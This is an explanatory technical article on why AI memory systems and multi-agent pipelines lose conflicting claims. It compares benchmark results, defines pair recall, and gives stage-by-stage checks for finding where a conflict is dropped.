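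A builder can test for both by taking 50 responses that people have already marked and making two altered copies of each, one with true but irrelevant details added and one with a needless caveat such as "Sources may differ on this". The irrelevant details shouldn't raise the judge's mark, and the caveat should lower it on control items. If the judge fails, scoring with separate yes-or-no questions ("Does the response name both counts?", "Does it commit to one?") makes a general impression of thoroughness less likely to affect the result.

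### Why rankings differ between benchmarks

Four memory systems appear in both MemConflict and TANGLE.

| System | MemConflict: overall accuracy | MemConflict: conflict recognition | TANGLE: conflicts preserved in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 55.4% | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Letta | 48.7% | 20.3% | 91.7% |
| A-Mem | 44.5% | 25.0% | 47.0% |
| Mem0 | 36.1% | 15.3% | 69.1% |

Only two of the six pairs of systems are in the same order in the first and last columns. MemOS drops from first to last, but it nearly ties with A-Mem, preserving only four fewer of the 541 conflicts.

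One reason is that a single valid note can be enough for MemConflict, while TANGLE requires every side of the conflict. A store that consolidates its notes might therefore score higher on MemConflict and lower on TANGLE, but neither paper tests whether this explains MemOS's results.

Benchmark settings also affect results. MemConflict's main experiment retrieved three notes per question, and these included the note supporting the right answer 67.1% of the time for MemOS and 62.0% for Letta. With five notes, the figures were 72.8% and 72.5%, nearly eliminating MemOS's lead. MemConflict's histories are also longer, at about 204,000 tokens per user compared with 48,000 in TANGLE. MemConflict asks each question as soon as the conflict is complete, while TANGLE waits until the memory systems have processed the whole history.

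A score is hard to interpret without knowing the software version, the model and the number of notes retrieved. MemConflict ran Mem0 with a small GPT-5 model, and it scored 12.2% on true updates. The company behind Mem0 reports 93.6% on LongMemEval's update questions for its redesigned software. The gap can't be attributed to the redesign, because the tests, models and testers all differ.

Even within one benchmark, the ranking of systems can depend on how the questions are weighted. The table below shows overall accuracy for three of the systems tested in MemConflict, recalculated for different mixes of questions.

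| Mix of questions | MemOS | Letta | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each kind of conflict, as published | 55.4% | 48.7% | 28.2% |
| The benchmark's actual mix, 73% true updates | 45.0% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| 90% true updates, 5% each of the other two kinds | 40.5% | 40.9% | 46.4% |

The order reverses between the first row and the last, even though each system's answers are the same. A buyer whose users mostly report real changes might prefer LangMem, while one whose users often misstate fixed facts would do better with MemOS. Buyers should therefore weight the separate scores by how often each case appears in their own logs, and test the exact version they plan to run.

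## Finding the stage at which a conflict was lost

Suppose the city and the operator both counted Alder Street's beds on 10 November, and the assistant answers "40" without mentioning the operator's 60. A test would mark this as a failure, but the score wouldn't show what to repair. Extraction may never have stored the operator's count, a later summary may have dropped it, the search may have missed it, or the model may have received both counts and used only one.

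### Following both claims through the system

The first step is to log the notes as first written, the store when the question arrives, the retrieved notes, the text the model finally receives, and the answer. The test builder knows both claims, so software can check for each one at every stage. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao et al., 2026) gives a rule for reading such a log: a stage is faulty if its input states a needed fact and its output doesn't. The repair should start at the earliest faulty stage.

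For a conflict, the log has to require both claims, because a model that receives only one can't report a disagreement. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, call the resulting measure pair recall:

pair recall after a stage = (conflicts with both claims present) / (all conflicts tested).

Suppose a test has ten questions like the one about Alder Street, and the retrieved notes contain the following.

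| Claims retrieved | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| Only the city's | 4 |
| Only the operator's | 3 |
| Neither | 0 |

The search found the city's claim for seven questions and the operator's for six, so it found 65% of the claims. But it found both claims for only three questions, a pair recall of 30%, and on the other seven even a perfect model would have missed the conflict. Pair recall can't be calculated from the separate rates, because rates of 70% and 60% are compatible with any pair recall from 30% to 60%. Pair recall drops most when the search returns few notes and one claim takes the other's place. A search that returns only one note can find half of the claims but never a pair. *PERSIST* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue, and *VL-DocIR* (2026), a benchmark for searching long documents, both report all-or-nothing measures of this kind alongside ordinary recall.

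The software also needs a strict definition of "present". A note about 60 beds on Alder Avenue doesn't count, and neither does a note that has lost an essential condition. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The store held enough to recover that condition, but the retrieved notes mentioned only "certain visits to places". A check for the word "postcard" would have wrongly recorded a success.

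A search of the store can miss evidence that is there, which makes a retrieval fault look like a storage fault. *EvalMem* (2026) found that a search using only the test question missed 29.8% of the evidence in the store. Adding the original evidence to the search terms reduced the misses to 11.3%, and a more thorough search reduced them to 4.4%. A builder should therefore search the store for the known claim, in several wordings, before concluding that extraction lost it.

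Summaries need their own entry in the log because they can lose information even when the prompt asks the model to keep it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined the summaries that coding agents write to free space in their context windows. The task included three rules against cheating, and the summary prompt asked the model to preserve constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex still dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Summaries may also drop bed counts, since *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) lists specific numbers and exceptions among the details that summaries discard first.

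### Replacing one stage at a time

A log shows where a claim disappeared, but not whether restoring it would have changed the answer. To find out, the builder reruns the same questions with perfect input at one stage after another. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, use three runs:

1. The system runs normally, with accuracy *A*₁.
2. The software hands the model every relevant note from the system's own store, with accuracy *A*₂. This removes retrieval faults.
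3. The software hands the model the relevant passages from the original history, with accuracy *A*₃. This removes storage faults as well.

The differences estimate how much each stage costs:

- retrieval loss = *A*₂ − *A*₁
- writing loss = *A*₃ − *A*₂
- answering loss = 1 − *A*₃

If a system gives the expected response to 40% of conflict questions normally, 55% with perfect retrieval and 85% with the original passages, it loses 15 points in retrieval, 30 in writing to memory and 15 in answering. Writing to memory loses the most, so its builder should work on extraction and summaries first.

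"Perfect" input has to include the competing claims without marking which is right. Supplying only the right value would remove the conflict from the test. Zhu and colleagues also run that version as an extra step, to determine whether a system failed to tell the claims apart or failed to use a claim at all.

Some experiments described earlier follow the same principle. TANGLE supplies either the complete memories, or conversations that a memory system must process. In the study of five personal sources, GPT-5.4 received the same extracted answers as the fusion method.

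One of Zhu and colleagues' cases shows why relying on the log alone can be misleading. A user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while Alex's app, CoinWatch, works with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app works with, six of seven memory systems answered "StarlingBank". Three of the six answered correctly with perfect retrieval. The other three, Mem0 and two systems that write summaries, did so only when given the original messages. Mem0 had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" referred to.

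One of the systems that perfect retrieval corrected was a plain search over the original messages. It had already found both banks but had missed the messages showing that CoinWatch belonged to Alex. If the log had recorded only whether the search found the two bank names, a reader would have wrongly attributed the error to the model instead of the search.

The stage that loses the most accuracy depends on the system's design. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested two small open models on 48 synthetic histories. Writing accounted for 80% of the accuracy lost by a memory made of model-written notes, whereas retrieval accounted for 81% of the loss in a RAG system with a basic search. The stage also affects what a repair requires. Rewriting the faulty notes without the original history never restored 90% of the target accuracy. With the original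 history, one model reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories, but the other reached it for none because it hit its output limit before finishing.

A language model can change its answer on a rerun even when nothing important has changed, so Jiang and colleagues compared each planted error with a harmless edit that only reordered sentences. Of the 267 answers that became wrong after a planted error, 209 became right again when the researchers restored the missing fact. Another 55, about a fifth, were chance changes or also occurred with the harmless edit. Without the comparison, the researchers would have blamed these on the planted errors.

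Perfect input is also tidier than real input, so it makes the model look better than it is. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the model reading Mem0's memory failed 2% of the time with clean evidence, but 20% of the time when they mixed the same evidence into the notes it normally received. A builder should run both versions. Retrieving more notes can make this problem worse. In *EvalMem*, retrieving twenty notes instead of ten found more of the needed evidence but lowered accuracy, because more of the notes were distractions.

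The test software needs checking as well. Goyal and Ray first confirmed that scores collapsed without any memory and recovered with the right evidence. These checks exposed four bugs, including one that scored conflicts incorrectly.

### When the store is closed to inspection

Many commercial products don't let a builder read the memory store or replace its contents. The builder can still ask for each claim separately, with "How many beds did the city count?" and "How many did the operator count?" If both answers are right but a question that names neither source produces only one count, the system has stored both claims and either fails to retrieve them together or leaves one out of its answer.

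Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *MemDerive* on questions whose answers depend on several stored facts, such as how many of an employee's trips went abroad. They tested two memory systems and a plain keyword search, asking about the intermediate facts first directly and then using only what the system had retrieved for the larger question. Accuracy was 86% to 94% when the questions were asked directly and 54% to 74% when they were answered from the larger question's retrieval. The facts were available, but the systems often failed to retrieve them all for the larger question.

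If a direct question fails, the builder can't tell whether the claim is missing or just hard to find. A direct question also contains helpful search words, such as "operator", that the caseworker might not use. Some products store users' questions, so each question should go to a fresh copy of the memory.

### Conflicts that disappear between agents

Some systems add another stage by dividing the reading among several agents. A lead agent assigns documents to workers, each with its own context window, and writes a report from what they send back. If one worker reads the city's count and another reads the operator's, neither worker's context contains any sign that its number is disputed.

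Zhang and colleagues' November 2026 study measured how often conflicts disappear this way. It used 11 tasks from the legal-work benchmark Harvey LAB in which agents review a company's documents and write a report on warning signs. The team planted 73 numerical conflicts, five to seven per task, by changing a recurring number in some folders but not others. The agents received the ordinary task instructions, which didn't mention the planted conflicts.

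GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 performed every task twice under each of three rules, giving 438 observations per rule. Under the first rule, one agent did everything. Under the second, a lead agent could use workers but could also read documents itself, and the workers' assignments could overlap. Under the third, the lead had to use workers, each worker had its own share of the documents, and the lead couldn't open any documents itself.

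Software recorded which of the conflicting numbers the agents read, which the workers reported, which reached the lead and which appeared in the final report. A judge model then decided whether the report flagged each discrepancy and compared the numbers accurately. The table gives pair recall at each stage and the share of conflicts detected.

| Stage | One agent | Optional delegation | Compulsory delegation |
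|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both claims | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers reported both | No workers | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Both reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both appeared in the final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Compulsory delegation found more of the evidence but detected fewer of the conflicts. Its workers collectively read both claims for 301 conflicts but reported both for only 106 (35.2%).

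For about half of the conflicts, the single agent never read both claims. It read both for about 220 conflicts but flagged only 71, so about two-thirds were lost after reading. The agent may have overlooked the disagreement, or the first claim may have left its context window before the second arrived. The log doesn't show which happened because it records everything the agent has read, not what was in its context window at any one time.

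Zhang and colleagues then split the 301 conflicts by who had read the claims under compulsory delegation, and compared the results with the single agent's on the same conflicts.

| Who read the claims under compulsory delegation | Conflicts | Detected with compulsory delegation | Detected by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

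Delegation helped when one worker happened to read both numbers and hurt when the numbers were split between workers. Workers left out at least one number in 73.2% of the split cases, and in 50.5% of cases even when one worker had read both.

The final report sometimes failed to flag a conflict even when the lead had received both numbers. It flagged 72.2% of conflicts when a single worker supplied both numbers, but only 17.1% (6 of 35) when they came from different workers. The lead may be worse at comparing separate reports, but a worker who reports both numbers may also have already noticed and explained the discrepancy. A replacement test could distinguish between these explanations by giving the lead the same two claims, once in a single report and once in two.

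Optional delegation did best for all three models, but workers can't explain much of the gain for the two GPT models. Those two models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and each model's workers reported both claims for only 1 of 146 conflicts. Claude Haiku 5.5 used workers in every run and detected 30.1% of conflicts, compared with 15.8% when working alone. Its results are the best evidence for letting workers' assignments overlap and the lead open the documents.

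The evidence for the fall in detection from 16.2% to 13.2% is weaker than the evidence for the loss between workers and lead. The fall amounts to 13 conflicts, and chance could produce a gap of that size even if the observations were independent, which they aren't. Detection fell for both GPT models but rose by two points for Haiku. Compulsory delegation also combined three changes (forced use of workers, separate document shares and a lead that couldn't read the sources), so the experiment can't show which one caused any decline.

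All the planted conflicts were numerical, and all three models were smaller models. Larger models might notice more conflicts, and conflicts in wording might be harder to preserve in a summary. The three rules shared the same fixed spending limit, so the results don't show how compulsory delegation would perform with more money. Instructions to look for inconsistent figures would probably have raised detection under every rule. Zhang and colleagues also found three cases in which the judge gave credit for a neighbouring comparison instead of the planted conflict.

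They didn't test a remedy. One inexpensive option to try is having every worker return a list of figures, with the subject, date and source of each, and using ordinary software to compare the lists before the lead starts writing.

### From symptom to next check

To use the table, the builder needs a log and a way to rerun the question. The builder should repeat each check a few times, since a single changed answer may be due to chance.

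| Symptom | Likely stage | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A claim is in the documents, but a thorough search of the store can't find it in any version of a note | Extraction | Run extraction again on that passage alone |
| The first note had the claim, but the current store doesn't | Update or summary | Compare the versions before and after each rewrite |
| The store has both values, but one lacks its subject, date or source | Extraction or summary | Supply the original passages and see whether the answer improves |
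| The store has both claims, but the search returns only one | Retrieval | Search for each claim separately, then supply both to the model |
| The search returns both values, but the model confuses what they refer to | Retrieval or extraction | Look for missing notes that identify each subject, and supply them |
| The search returns both claims, but the model's input contains only one | Trimming or summarising before the answer | Compare the retrieved notes with the exact text sent to the model |
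| Workers read both claims, but the lead receives only one | Hand-off between agents | Give the lead both claims with their sources and run it again |
| The model receives both claims and mentions only one | Answering | Ask directly whether the sources disagree, then try a prompt that requires a comparison |
| The answer is right with the two claims alone but wrong with the usual input | Answering, with distracting notes from retrieval | Remove the irrelevant notes a few at a time |
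| The answer is wrong even with the complete original passages | Answering, or an error in the test | Have a person answer from the same passages without seeing the key |
| The store is closed, and direct questions recover both claims | Retrieval or answering | Put both recovered claims in the prompt and ask the original question again |
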